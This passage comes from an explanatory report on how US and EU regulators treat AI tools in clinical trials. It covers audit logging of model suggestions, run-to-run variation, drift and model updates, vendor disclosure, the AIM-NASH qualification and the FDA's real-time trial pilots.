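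In October 2024, the FDA published *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations*, a set of questions and answers on applying Part 11 to trials. The agency doesn't intend to check whether a hospital's own record system complies with Part 11, but it expects compliance once the data enter the sponsor's trial system. It accepts validation in proportion to risk. None of the questions is specifically about AI.

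The data governance section of E6(R3) covers data from capture to destruction. The sponsor or investigator responsible for a system should validate it before use and validate later changes according to risk, considering both existing and new data. They should also decide which metadata (such as who entered a value and when) to review and keep.

Only the EMA addresses AI directly, in its *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023). The guideline covers AI used for recruitment, eligibility and the coding of events, but it adds no requirements beyond those for all systems and leaves AI-specific ones to a possible future annex. Its definition of AI includes simple if-then rules, so it covers hand-written filters, which appear to fall outside the EMA's reflection paper on AI. The EMA's planned guidance on AI in clinical development may supply the missing AI-specific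 requirements. HMA/EMA's *Data and AI in medicines regulation* (2026), a joint work plan with the heads of the national medicines agencies, schedules that work for 2026 to 2028.

| Document | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Yes, in the US |
| FDA questions and answers, October 2024 | No, final guidance |
| E6(R3) | No in the US. In the EU, trial law requires sponsors and investigators to follow the principles of GCP |
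| EMA guideline on computerised systems | No, but it sets out what EU inspectors expect |

Several general expectations in the EMA guideline are awkward to apply to AI. Forms should not fill in data fields automatically unless the value comes from data already entered and nobody can edit it. A language model that drafts an adverse event entry for a nurse to accept with one click seems to break this rule. A safer design would show the suggestion beside an empty field and have the nurse make the entry. The sponsor also should not change an investigator's data automatically without the investigator's authorisation, so a sponsor's tool can query a doubtful entry but needs that authorisation to correct it automatically.

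The EMA also treats a system as inherently riskier if people use it for something other than its original purpose. This would apply to a general-purpose chatbot that a site uses to judge eligibility, even if it performs well.

### Two sample log entries

The EMA expects an audit trail to show what changed, who changed it, when and, where applicable, why. It also expects data to be traceable to the person or system that produced them, and machine accounts to be easy to tell apart from human ones. For an AI output, this means recording the model's suggestion and the person's decision as separate events.

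The invented entries below do this for the woman in the running example.

| Field | Eligibility suggestion | Safety flag |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Screening code S-0417 | Participant 07-012 |
| Task | Protocol version 3, exclusion 4: stroke in the past 90 days | Find serious adverse events missing from the trial's records |
| Input version | Record extract of 14 April 2026, 06:00 UTC, with the five passages the model received | Nurse's note, version 1, received 9 June 2026, 10:20 UTC |
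| Model version | Model M, build 2.3.1; retrieval software 1.8 | Model M, build 2.3.1 |
| Prompt and settings | Prompt set 4; temperature 0; one run | Prompt set 7; temperature 0; one run; flag at 0.30 or above |
| Output | "Not enough information: 'recent stroke' in letter, no date" | "Possible faint with hospital admission", score 0.91; quotes "passed out, admitted" |
| Time of output | 14 April, 06:42 UTC, machine account | 9 June, 10:24 UTC, machine account |
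| Reviewer | Coordinator, own account; opened 15 April, 09:10 UTC | Investigator, own account; opened 9 June, 13:15 UTC |
| Decision | Criterion doesn't exclude her; sent to investigator, 09:31 UTC | Flag accepted; reported to sponsor, 14:05 UTC |
| Reason | Discharge letter dates the stroke to March 2024; the phrase came from an old note | Two-night stay confirmed by phone; drug may have lowered blood pressure |

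The passages show whether an error came from the search or from the model's reading of them. The model's explanation is weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer. Its score can be treated as the probability that the answer is right only if someone has checked that, for example, answers scored 0.91 are correct about 91% of the time.

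The safety entry gives a time for each step, so the sponsor can calculate a reporting deadline from whichever step triggers it. If the investigator later changes her mind about the cause, the system should add a new entry and keep the old one.

Log entries, like alerts, can undermine blinding. The EMA warns against revealing the treatment to blinded staff through audit trails, so the system may need to hide the tool's explanation from them.

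### When the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one partly at random. The "temperature" setting controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the software picks the most likely piece. Answers can still vary at this setting, because a busy server may group requests differently and round its calculations slightly differently each time.

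The log has to contain the language model's original answer, because a second run on the same input might produce "met" where the coordinator saw "not met". With conventional software, a site could often store just the input and the version, then run the program again to reproduce the output.

The log should also contain every run. Suppose a patient doesn't meet a criterion, but the model wrongly answers "met" in 20% of runs. A coordinator who is keen to fill the trial and tries up to five times has a 67% chance of getting that answer at least once. If the log keeps only the last run, the wrong answer will look like an ordinary suggestion. Some tools run a prompt several times and take the majority answer. For these, the log should hold each answer and the rule for combining them. For an agent, it should also hold each search and action.

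Before the trial, the sponsor can measure how much the tool's answers vary between runs. The FDA suggests in its draft guidance on AI that repeatability studies may help quantify the uncertainty of a model's output. A team could run the tool five times on each of 200 patients' records and count the patients it flags in some runs but not others. If there are 10, the result for about 5% of patients depends partly on chance, and a coordinator could read those records in full.

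### Keeping records of people the tool rejected

In the earlier search of 10,000 records, the tool did not flag 9,330 patients. With 13 questions per patient, as in RECTIFIER, a full log of the search would hold 130,000 answers and the passages used to produce them. Some passages might mention HIV or depression, and most of the log would concern people who never agreed to join a trial and may not know that a tool searched their records.

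The hospital has good reason to keep some record of the patients the tool rejected. If it later finds that the tool misread the rule on kidney disease, it needs to know which patients were wrongly rejected. But the GDPR lets it keep only the personal data its purpose requires, and only for as long as necessary. The EMA guideline notes an exception for trial participants, who can't have their data erased because erasure could bias the safety results. Rejected patients aren't participants, so the exception doesn't obviously cover them.

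It is also unclear how long the entries should be kept. EU trial law requires sponsors and investigators to keep the trial master file, which contains the trial's essential documents, for at least 25 years after the trial ends. Keeping the details of 9,330 rejected patients for that long would be hard to justify.

A reasonable compromise would be for the hospital to keep a short entry for most rejected patients, with the hospital's record number, the date of the extract, the model and prompt versions, the score and a code for the criterion that ruled the patient out. It would keep full entries only for the random 5% it audits. After enrolment closes and it has resolved any errors, the hospital could delete the entries that identify patients and keep the totals by group. The sponsor would receive only the totals. Even a short entry is health data, because a code for "excluded: HIV" reveals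 a diagnosis, so few people should be able to see it.

### Drift and updates

Drift is a change in a model's performance that can occur even if nobody changes the model. It happens when the incoming data differ from the data the developers used. For example, a hospital might introduce a new note template, change the units of a laboratory test or start treating a different mix of patients. An update is a change to the tool itself, such as to the model, the prompt, the retrieval software or the cut-off.

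Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a problem in drug manufacturing that could easily happen in a trial. A company used an AI tool to rate the risk of production incidents, and the quality team approved each rating. The tool never rated incidents at one packaging site above medium. It had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it gave low ratings when it couldn't find words such as "sterile". Each rating looked plausible by itself, and reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results by site. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that wasn't in its training data.

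Adding a hospital to a trial is a similar change. The sponsor should first test the tool on that hospital's records, even if it has worked well at 20 others.

Monitoring should catch gradual changes too. EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) suggests having people classify a routine sample of cases by hand, or using test sets from an outside quality programme, and setting the lowest acceptable performance in advance. It also calls for a plan for suspending or retiring the model. Counting flags also helps because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it can miss a decline in quality, since the total stays the same if a tool loses 10 true flags and gains 10 false ones.

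### What the FDA and the EMA expect when a model changes

The FDA uses "life cycle maintenance" to mean planned monitoring of a model and management of changes to it, so that it stays suitable for its context of use. The agency says it usually assesses AI on locked data and a model's output at one point in time. Its maintenance advice is for models that stay in use longer, and almost all the details are about manufacturing.

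A manufacturer would monitor the model's performance and put any change to the model or the production process through its change management system. Depending on the effect of a change, the manufacturer might have to repeat parts of the credibility assessment plan, including retraining and retesting the model. It may also have to report changes that affect performance to the FDA under existing rules. The manufacturer's plan would state what it measures, how often, and what result triggers a retest. The manufacturer could agree with the FDA in advance on which changes it can make without asking first.

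Most of this would transfer well to a trial, but the FDA hasn't explained how. A trial site has no pharmaceutical quality system to hold the plan, and the reporting rules the FDA cites are for approved products. In a trial, the closest equivalent is the duty to amend the protocol. US sponsors must submit an amendment before making a change that significantly affects participants' safety or, in later phases, the scope or scientific quality of the study. Switching to a new language model might require an amendment if it is used to decide who can go home after a dose, but probably not if it only helps a coordinator search records.

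The EMA is stricter about models that analyse data in pivotal trials. Sponsors must freeze these models before learning who received which treatment. That rule doesn't clearly apply to tools that recruit participants or search notes for adverse events. But for any model with high patient risk or high regulatory impact, the EMA expects a new evaluation after every non-trivial change to the supporting software or hardware. Freezing the model is not enough, because its answers could change if new retrieval software gives it different passages.

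A sponsor can't freeze everything, because the EMA expects timely security patches. Keeping a safety tool unchanged for consistency would also put participants at risk if staff discovered that it missed seizures. A better rule would be to require a decision, a test and a logged date for every change, and to add extra human checks during the test.

### The manufacturing annex as a comparison

Draft Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing rules is much more specific than anything regulators have written for trials. The European Commission drafted it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of inspectorates. It doesn't apply to recruitment or safety monitoring, but it gives some idea of what a future annex for trials might contain.

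PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers machine learning models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models would have to be static and always give the same output for the same input. The draft therefore says companies should not use language models for critical tasks. Companies could use them for other tasks if a qualified person takes responsibility for the output.

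Companies would have to document every change to the model, the system or the process around it, and fully justify any decision not to retest. They would also watch for unauthorised changes and for drift in the incoming data. A new model would have to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company would first need to measure how well its staff do the job. A company that has tested a model less because a person checks its output would have to keep records of those checks.

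In a trial, this would probably allow a language model to suggest candidates to a coordinator, but not to find serious adverse events. A complete ban on the second use seems too strict, because the safety tool in the earlier example found 38 events, most of which staff would have missed. A tool that sometimes gives different answers may still be much better than no search at all. The rules on change control and on measuring current performance would be useful for trials without changes.

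The final manufacturing annex may not keep the ban on generative AI. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for a summer 2026 workshop on the annex, reports that the responses suggested support for allowing generative AI. The agency asked experts whether guardrails could make it safe enough, and how these would stay effective when the underlying model changes. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) aims to send a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. In early November 2026, the annex was still a draft.

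### A new language model halfway through enrolment

Suppose a trial has enrolled 300 of the 600 participants it needs when the vendor of its pre-screening tool replaces the tool's language model. The interface does not change. One hospital uses the tool to search about 500 records a week.

The quickest way to detect the change is an alert when the version number in the log changes. If the vendor uses the same name for both models, the hospital could run the same 50 stored records every morning and check whether an unusual number of answers have changed. Counting flags takes longer. The old model flagged 6.7% of records, or about 34 a week. If the new one flags 4.7%, the hospital will see about 24 a week, and the drop could be due to chance. After four weeks it will have about 95 flags instead of 134, a difference that would almost never occur by chance.

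The hospital should then go back to the old version or search by hand until it has assessed the new one. The EMA recognises that vendors sometimes update systems at short notice, but says nobody should use new functions until the responsible party has validated them or reviewed the vendor's evidence.

The impact assessment should cover everything the new model has done since the switch. An investigator has confirmed the eligibility of each person who enrolled, so the main concern is the people the model didn't flag. If four weeks passed before anyone noticed the switch, there are about 1,900 such patients, and the hospital can search their records again with whichever model passes the retest. If the new model also searches patient notes for adverse events, staff should check those notes first, because the reporting deadlines still apply.

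For the retest, the hospital runs both models on the same 120 patients, all known to be eligible. The patients belong to two groups, such as those with full records and those with sparse ones.

| | Eligible | Old model finds | New model finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | 96 | 91 | 86 |
| Sparse records | 24 | 17 | 22 |
| Total | 120 | 108 | 108 |

Both models have a sensitivity of 90%, so comparing only the totals would show no change. But the new model does better for patients with sparse records and worse for those with full ones. The evidence for this is still weak. Suppose that among the 24 patients with sparse records, only the new model found six and only the old model found one. If the models were equally good for this group, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. The hospital would need more patients with sparse records to be sure, and it should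 also test specificity on ineligible patients.

If the mix of people who enroll matches the mix the tool finds, people with sparse records will make up about 20% of participants after the switch, compared with 16% before. The comparison between the drug and placebo remains fair, but the average benefit may shift slightly. With the benefits assumed in the earlier sparse-records example, it would fall from about 8.7 to 8.4 hospital admissions prevented per 100 people.

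A change to the recruitment model causes more trouble if the trial adjusts its randomisation ratio at about the same time. If the trial starts assigning two people to the drug for every one on placebo, the drug group will contain a larger share of late recruits than the placebo group. The statisticians should compare the treatments within each period and then combine the results. A trial without a control group cannot make this comparison, so a change in who joins could look like a change in how well the drug works.

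Switching to a new safety model during a trial can raise the number of recorded events even if the drug is no more dangerous, just as introducing a tool midway can. For example, the old model might find 80% of serious events and the new one 95%. Running the new model on the earlier notes would make data from before and after the change more comparable, and it fits the advice in E6(R3) to consider data already collected. The sponsor should also keep the old model's outputs, since they show what staff knew at the time, and have reviewers ready, because some of the newly found events may need expedited reports.

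Changing the model makes participants least comparable when the model measures the trial's outcome. If the old model reads everyone's first heart scan and the new one reads the last, and the new one gives readings two points higher, every participant will appear to improve by two points even if their heart has not changed. The sponsor should keep the old model for the whole trial or have one model read all the scans again. In a pivotal trial, the sponsor would have to consult the regulator before changing the model.

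### Vendors that will not disclose their training data

Many companies that sell language models don't disclose what they trained them on. Drapeau (2026) notes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that this conflicts with draft Annex 22, which requires proof that test data are independent. If the test cases were in the training data, a high score may reflect memorisation. Without disclosure, a sponsor also can't tell which patients are underrepresented in the training data, or whether the model has memorised personal details that someone could extract. The EMA regards large language models as particularly prone to such memorisation.

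The information a sponsor must obtain about a model depends on how the model is used. The FDA asks for more detail about pre-training when the model poses more risk, so it might ask for little about a model used to search records. If a vendor's model carries high patient risk or high regulatory impact, the EMA expects the manufacturer to have provided development details through the EMA's qualification procedure for that specific use. A vendor that keeps its training data secret would struggle to provide those details.

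The EU requires validation records for every system. EMA's *Notice to sponsors on validation and qualification of computerised systems* (2026) requires sponsors to be able to show inspectors these records, whoever did the validation. If a vendor refuses to share its system requirements, allow audits before purchase or give inspectors access, its systems "shall not be used in clinical trials", however many other sponsors use them. If the records are missing, inspectors may recommend that EMA disregard the affected data when it evaluates the drug.

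A sponsor can therefore sometimes accept secrecy about training data, but not about testing. Before the trial, its contract with the vendor should secure:

- the system's requirements and the vendor's test results for each version, with known defects
- access for auditors and inspectors for as long as the trial's records must exist, even if the vendor closes
- the exact version in use, advance notice of changes and the right to stay on the old version while the sponsor tests the new one
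- immediate notice of data or security breaches, because EU sponsors have seven days to report serious ones
- a promise not to train models on the trial's data, and a full export of the logs

The sponsor can also make up for some of the secrecy by running its own tests. Records that a hospital created after the developer finished training the model can't have been in the training data. If the hospital has never sent them to the vendor, they make a sound test set, and the sponsor can include enough patients from each important group to check for bias. These tests don't show what the model may have memorised about other people, so the sponsor still needs the vendor's written account of how it handled personal data.

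The hardest case is a small vendor that builds its tool on a large company's language model. The vendor may open all its own files to an inspector but have no power to let the inspector audit the large company. Read literally, the EMA notice could rule out such a tool, even for a simple record search. Inspectors might instead treat the language model as a component, much like a commercial database, and accept thorough tests of the whole tool. The EMA hasn't said which view it takes. A sponsor that wants more certainty could choose a model it can download and run on its own servers. The training data may still be secret, but nobody can replace the model without the sponsor's knowledge.

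## Dealing with the regulator before, during and after the trial

Regulators can question an AI tool long after a sponsor has chosen it, so it is better to find out what they expect before the trial starts. The FDA and the EMA both give advice at that stage. The FDA is also testing ways to follow trials while they run, using software that selects what the agency sees.

### Asking for advice before the trial

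In its draft guidance on AI, the FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss a model's risk rating and test plan early. The sponsor should bring at least the question of interest, the context of use, the risk rating and the proposed tests. The test plan can be fairly general at first, and the sponsor can add details after the agency responds.

The sponsor of Drug A, the hypothetical drug with a life-threatening reaction, should first ask the FDA what rate of reactions at home it would accept. The earlier example assumed one in 5,000, which would take about 15,000 participants to demonstrate. If the FDA wanted one in 50,000, the sponsor would need about 150,000 participants and should give up on using the model alone.

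Sponsors usually discuss a tool tied to one drug in a formal meeting with the FDA, such as the pre-IND meeting they can request before applying to test a drug in people. The FDA also lists programmes for particular purposes. One, the Center for Clinical Trial Innovation in the agency's drug centre, discusses AI in trial designs before sponsors formally submit them. Others cover novel designs, digital health technologies such as wearable sensors, and computer models that guide drug development. A sponsor that uses one of these programmes for a specific drug should tell the review team, since those reviewers will later judge the trial.

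None of the listed programmes is specific to tools that search records or clinic notes during a trial. The one for drug safety covers only marketed drugs. A sponsor would probably have to ask about such a tool at a formal meeting, where the limited time is also needed for questions about dosing and outcomes. A hospital that runs its own matching tool across many trials has no drug application under which to ask its question. It can email the drug centre's AI team, but an informal reply is unlikely to settle much.

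The EMA's scientific advice works much like an FDA meeting. The sponsor asks questions about its planned studies and proposes answers, and the agency responds in confidence. The advice doesn't bind the national authorities that authorise trials, so a sponsor may need to ask them as well. The EMA and the FDA also have qualification procedures, in which they assess a method for a defined use that can apply to many drugs.

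| Route | Best suited to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FDA formal meeting | A tool in one drug's trials | Feedback on the risk rating and test plan |
| FDA qualification of a drug development tool | A tool for many companies' trials | Acceptance for a defined use in any suitable drug programme |
| EMA scientific advice | A tool in one drug's trials | Confidential answers to the sponsor's questions |
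| EMA qualification | A method for many companies' trials | Confidential advice while evidence is incomplete, or a public opinion once it is sufficient |

Qualification would rarely be worth the effort for a pre-screening tool used in a single trial. It makes more sense for a vendor that wants dozens of sponsors to rely on the same product without having to justify its use to the regulator each time.

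### What satisfied the EMA about AIM-NASH

The EMA's first qualification opinion on an AI-based method was for AIM-NASH, a tool that helps pathologists read liver biopsies. The tool is for trials in MASH (formerly NASH), a fatty liver disease that causes inflammation and scarring. Biopsies can determine both who may join these trials and whether the drug worked, and the opinion covers both uses.

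According to Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease* (2025), the tool's developers trained it on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who had assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. The size of a training set doesn't show that a model works, and the EMA's human medicines committee accepted the tool on evidence that it could reliably determine disease activity, with less variability in the readings.

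Reducing variability helps because random reading errors can hide a drug's effect. Suppose the true change in a disease score varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each reading adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Measuring the change takes two readings, so the total variance is 1.5² + 1² + 1², or 4.25. Halving the reading error reduces the variance to 2.75. Since the number of participants a trial needs is proportional to this variance, the trial could need about 35% fewer participants.

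But consistent readings can still be wrong. If a tool scored every biopsy one point too high, its readings would be consistent, but the trial would admit people whose disease was too mild. A pathologist therefore remains responsible for the result. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA cleared 1st AI tool for liver disease trials*, pathologists review the entire slide as well as the tool's output before accepting or rejecting its scores.

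The final stages took about four months. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) records that a working party agreed a draft on 31 October 2024, a seven-week public consultation followed, and the committee adopted the opinion on 27 February 2025. According to VPH Institute's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)*, the committee can now accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid in applications for new MASH treatments. The developer, PathAI (2025), says this includes primary outcomes, the main results on which a trial depends. The FDA (2025) qualified the tool on 8 December 2025, more than nine months after the EMA.

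AIM-NASH is a useful precedent because it shows that a regulator will accept AI in deciding who enters a trial if an expert confirms each result. It is only a partial precedent for recruitment, mainly because a pathologist looks at every slide, while nobody reads most of the records a recruitment tool rejects when a hospital searches 10,000 of them. The recruitment task also changes with each protocol, whereas AIM-NASH applies the same scoring system to the same kind of image every time.

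The precedent is even weaker for finding adverse events, because thousands of biopsies were available from earlier trials, while the sponsor of Drug A has only 30 people who reacted. A tool that codes adverse events looks like a better candidate for qualification. It uses a standard dictionary, companies hold large numbers of coded reports, and a person can check each code against the original report. A vendor would still have to show that the tool doesn't make unexpected reactions look expected.

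### Two trials that report to the FDA as they run

On 28 April 2026, the FDA announced two proof-of-concept trials that report safety signals and outcomes to the agency in real time. AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a phase 2 trial in people with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. It includes sites at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas and the University of Pennsylvania. Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is a phase 1b trial in limited-stage small cell lung cancer. At the time of the announcement, the FDA had received and validated signals from TRAVERSE, while Amgen was still choosing its sites.

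Both trials use software from a company called Paradigm Health. Clinical Research News' *FDA Piloting Real-Time Review of Clinical Trial Data From AstraZeneca, Amgen* (2026) describes how it works, which comes down to four steps:

1. The FDA and the sponsor agree on which events and results the software should report.
2. Staff at the trial site enter information in the patient's health record.
3. The software collects data from health records and other sources and checks them against the agreed criteria.
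4. When the data meet a criterion, the software sends the signal to the sponsor and the FDA at the same time.

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said reviewers would see events such as a patient developing a fever or going into hospital, or a radiologist reporting that a tumour has shrunk. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*, quotes Makary's complaint that sponsors now enter data by hand in several systems and package the data at the end of each phase. The FDA doesn't want raw patient records. Jeremy Walsh, its chief AI officer at the time, asked whether the agency could make decisions from signals alone.

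It is unclear how much of this is AI. A simple rule can detect a temperature above 38°C, but finding a tumour measurement in a radiologist's free text probably takes a language model or something similar. The company's software evaluates the data "algorithmically", which could mean by written rules or by a model. The difference matters because a written rule is much easier to test.

The arrangement also affects the reporting deadlines. Suppose the woman who fainted had been in a real-time trial, and the software had sent "hospital admission" to the sponsor and the FDA on Monday morning. The FDA would know when the sponsor received that information. If the reaction turned out to be life-threatening, unexpected and possibly due to the drug, the sponsor could hardly argue that its seven days began on Thursday, when a physician first opened the case. The sponsor would still have to file the expedited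 report, because the signal wouldn't include the sponsor's judgement on whether the drug was the cause.

A regulator who sees events early can protect participants, but only from events that the software finds. If the software misses a hospital admission, neither the sponsor nor the FDA receives a signal, so their two reviews look independent but miss the same event. The FDA can't detect the omission from the data it gets because it doesn't receive the underlying records. Someone at the site would have to compare the signals with hospital admissions, as for any other safety tool.

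### Noise, blinding and the data monitoring committee

Schell reports in *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot* that critics fear blurred boundaries between sponsors and regulators and pressure to react to immature signals. Sarah Moeller, a consultant on inspections, objected that real-time reporting doesn't ensure that the data are sound, that patients consented properly, or that safety staff and the data monitoring committee have reviewed the data.

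Immature signals can be misleading. Suppose a reaction affects 20% of people at a dose that doctors would consider acceptable for a serious cancer. There is about a 10% chance that at least two of the first three participants have it. Someone who sees each case as it happens could stop the trial or lower the dose, although the rate among 30 participants might have been unremarkable.

In larger trials, the problem comes from comparing the treatment groups too often. If a drug has no effect on the rate of an event, a single comparison at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With 10 evenly spaced comparisons as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and with 100 it is about 37%. Statisticians deal with this by setting stricter limits for early comparisons. Those limits work only if everyone with access to the data, including the FDA, follows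 them.

Amgen's chief medical officer, Paul Burton, replied that "pragmatic does not mean less rigorous" and that patient safety and data integrity remain central. He said the company mainly wanted to learn whether this kind of trial could work credibly. Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania said it was too early to promise gains in efficiency, because staff need time to set up and learn the system. These positions are reasonable for a pilot, but they won't stop anyone from overreacting to three early cases. The requirement to agree on signals in advance is a better safeguard, and it would be stronger if the FDA and the sponsor also agreed on how many events should trigger a review and who would carry it out.

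Blinding matters less in early trials where everyone knows who is receiving the drug, but it would matter much more if the FDA reached its stated goal of real-time trials in all phases. Even signals without treatment codes can reveal whether a drug works. Suppose half the participants receive the drug, and past studies suggest that tumours shrink in 5% of people on the comparator. If the signals show shrinkage in 25% of all participants, the sponsor can infer a rate of about 45% on the drug. The sponsor might then change the trial in ways that favour the drug, or investors might learn the result before the trial ends.

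To avoid this, outcome signals in a blinded real-time trial could go to the FDA and the data monitoring committee but not to the sponsor's trial team. Safety signals are harder to restrict, because the sponsor needs them to meet its reporting duties, but they could go only to a separate safety team.

The committee's role also needs protecting. If an FDA reviewer phones the sponsor about a cluster of fevers, the sponsor may feel obliged to act before the committee has compared the groups. If the reviewer says nothing, the sponsor might mistake silence for agreement that a signal is harmless. The committee's charter could require the sponsor to pass the FDA's questions about group differences to the committee, and state when the committee must hold an extra meeting. The sponsor and the investigators would remain responsible for participants' safety, whatever the FDA has seen.

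### The pilot for AI in early-phase trials

Alongside the two trials, the FDA announced plans for a broader pilot and asked the public how to run it. In its request for information, the FDA proposed recruiting sponsors of early-phase trials and asked whether to prioritize particular uses, such as recruitment and safety monitoring. It also asked how long the pilot should last, what role patient groups should play and what to compare the AI with, such as past trials, current trials without AI or simulations.

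The choice of comparator could determine whether AI appears to speed up recruitment. If a trial with AI recruits 30 people in four months and a similar trial took eight months to recruit as many two years earlier, the tool may have helped, or the newer drug may have attracted more interest. A concurrent trial without AI is a somewhat better comparison. Randomly assigning patients to AI or manual screening, as the RECTIFIER study did, is better still, and is practical for recruitment because the hospital can randomise patients before anyone joins the trial.

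The FDA (2026) extended the deadline for comments from 29 May to 29 June after a request for more time. Almost 240 organisations and individuals responded, and many of the comments asked what the pilot was for. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, summarises three of the main responses:

- PhRMA, the trade group for large drug companies in the US, wanted the pilot to cover common uses of AI and to look at how sponsors can choose suitable tools from outside vendors. It also asked the FDA to protect trade secrets and to confirm that taking part wouldn't delay a sponsor's ordinary meetings.
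- BIO, the biotechnology trade group, couldn't tell whether the FDA mainly wanted real-time data or wider use of AI. It asked whether "real-time" data meant raw health records, unchecked trial data or data that the sponsor had already cleaned.
- The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy asked which regulatory gap the pilot would close. It considered the proposed three to six months too short and warned that not every decision benefits from speed.

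BIO's question about data matters most for safety. Raw data arrive quickly but contain errors, such as a planned hospital admission that looks like an emergency. Cleaned data are more reliable, but the delay while the sponsor checks them may remove much of the benefit of real-time reporting. A sensible compromise would be to send signals of possible deaths and life-threatening reactions immediately, labelled as unchecked, and to wait for cleaned data on everything else.

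Duke-Margolis also seems right about the timetable. Suppose 10 trials join, and their participants have 60 serious adverse events in six months. If the AI tools find 54 of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 80% to 95%. The trials would probably use several different tools, so the FDA would learn even less about each one. It might learn in six months whether data flow correctly, but that is hardly enough time to tell whether participants are safer.

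In two of its other questions, BIO asked the FDA to use the voluntary pilot to settle issues that affect every trial: whether sponsors should disclose AI in protocols and consent forms, and whether an AI recommendation on dosing or safety would require a protocol amendment. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would require the protocol to describe any planned use of AI, but the US has no equivalent proposal.

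The FDA planned to publish its selection criteria in July and choose participants in August. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have announced either, so the pilot has probably not begun. In September the FDA (2026) began accepting applications for the Expedited IND Pilot, which is a separate programme.

### What to submit and what to keep for inspectors

After the trial, the sponsor must decide how much to say about each tool in its marketing application. If the draft guidance covers a model, the sponsor should already have agreed with the FDA whether to submit the credibility assessment report or keep it on file. A reviewer who first learns of the model from the application may ask for tests that are no longer possible.

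A reasonable division would look like this:

| Tool | In the application | On file for inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Record search that suggests candidates | A sentence or two on how sites found participants | Test results, search settings and audits of unflagged records |
| Model that codes adverse events | The coding method, and its error rate if errors could change the safety findings | Each suggested code and the reviewer's decision |
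| Model that decides who stays in hospital | The full credibility assessment report | Each prediction, what staff did and what happened to the participant |
| Model that measures the trial's main outcome | The report, the analysis plan and any qualification opinion | Original scans, each reading and the model's version history |

An application might run to many thousands of pages, and reviewers may use AI to read it. Bilodeau describes Elsa, the FDA's language model, which staff can use to summarise and write reports. The agency has announced plans to use AI agents in reviews and inspections. PhRMA asked the FDA to hold any AI it uses in the pilot to the standards it expects of companies, with documented credibility assessments, control of changes and human review before an output influences a decision. The request is fair, because a summary that omits a model's weak result for older participants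 could mislead a reviewer, just as a bad record extract could mislead a coordinator.

Inspectors check whether the records support what the sponsor told the regulator. US regulations allow FDA staff to see, copy and verify the records that sponsors and investigators must keep for a trial. If the FDA approves the drug, these records must generally be kept for two years after approval, whereas the EU requires 25 years. A sponsor running a trial in both places should plan for the longer period.

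As with Part 11, the FDA's right of access is clearer for output about participants than for a log of people a search rejected. An inspector could still ask how the site found its participants, and a site with no record of the search would have trouble answering.

An inspector will learn more about a safety tool by starting from hospital admissions than from the tool's flags. The inspector could pick 10 admissions from the hospital's list and ask when each note arrived, whether the tool flagged it, who read it and when the report went out. Sponsors can rehearse this before a real inspection, so that they have time to fix any problems they find. For example, staff might need three days to reconstruct one case, or be unable to find out which version of the model was running.

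Inspectors also interview staff, and may ask a coordinator why she accepted a particular suggestion from the tool. Answering only that she followed the tool could imply that nobody had really checked the suggestion. The investigator should be able to explain what the tool does, what it does badly and how to switch it off, without calling the vendor.

When an FDA inspector finds problems, the site or sponsor receives a list of observations and can reply. Serious violations may lead to a warning letter, which the agency normally publishes. These letters are an unreliable guide to how often AI causes problems in trials. If a tool led a site to enroll ineligible patients, the letter might cite only a failure to follow the protocol, since that is the rule the investigator broke. Regulators could make these cases easier to learn from by recording whether software contributed to a finding.

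### Where the FDA's draft stands

The FDA's guidance of January 2025 was still a draft in early December 2026. The FDA says on its page about AI in drug development that more than 800 comments on an earlier discussion paper helped shape the draft. Commenters on the draft wanted clearer terms, worked examples and lighter demands for low-risk models and models bought from vendors. They also disagreed with parts of its scope. The agency hasn't announced when it will respond to these requests in a final version.

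The drug centre's list of guidance planned for 2026 is of little help. Eglovitch reports that the July update contains 85 documents, but the centre isn't bound by the list and can publish other guidance. In November, the FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for the technology a key priority but gave no date for the draft.

The agency's leadership has changed repeatedly. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Walsh left at about the same time. Kyle Diamantas took over as acting commissioner and said that AI remained a top priority, but submitted a resignation effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). The new acting commissioner is Sara Brenner, a former FDA official and an adviser to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. (Scripps News, *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). A permanent appointment may take time,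 as the White House has withdrawn its nominee, Heidi Overton, who had lost the backing of some Senate Republicans (Scripps News, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026).

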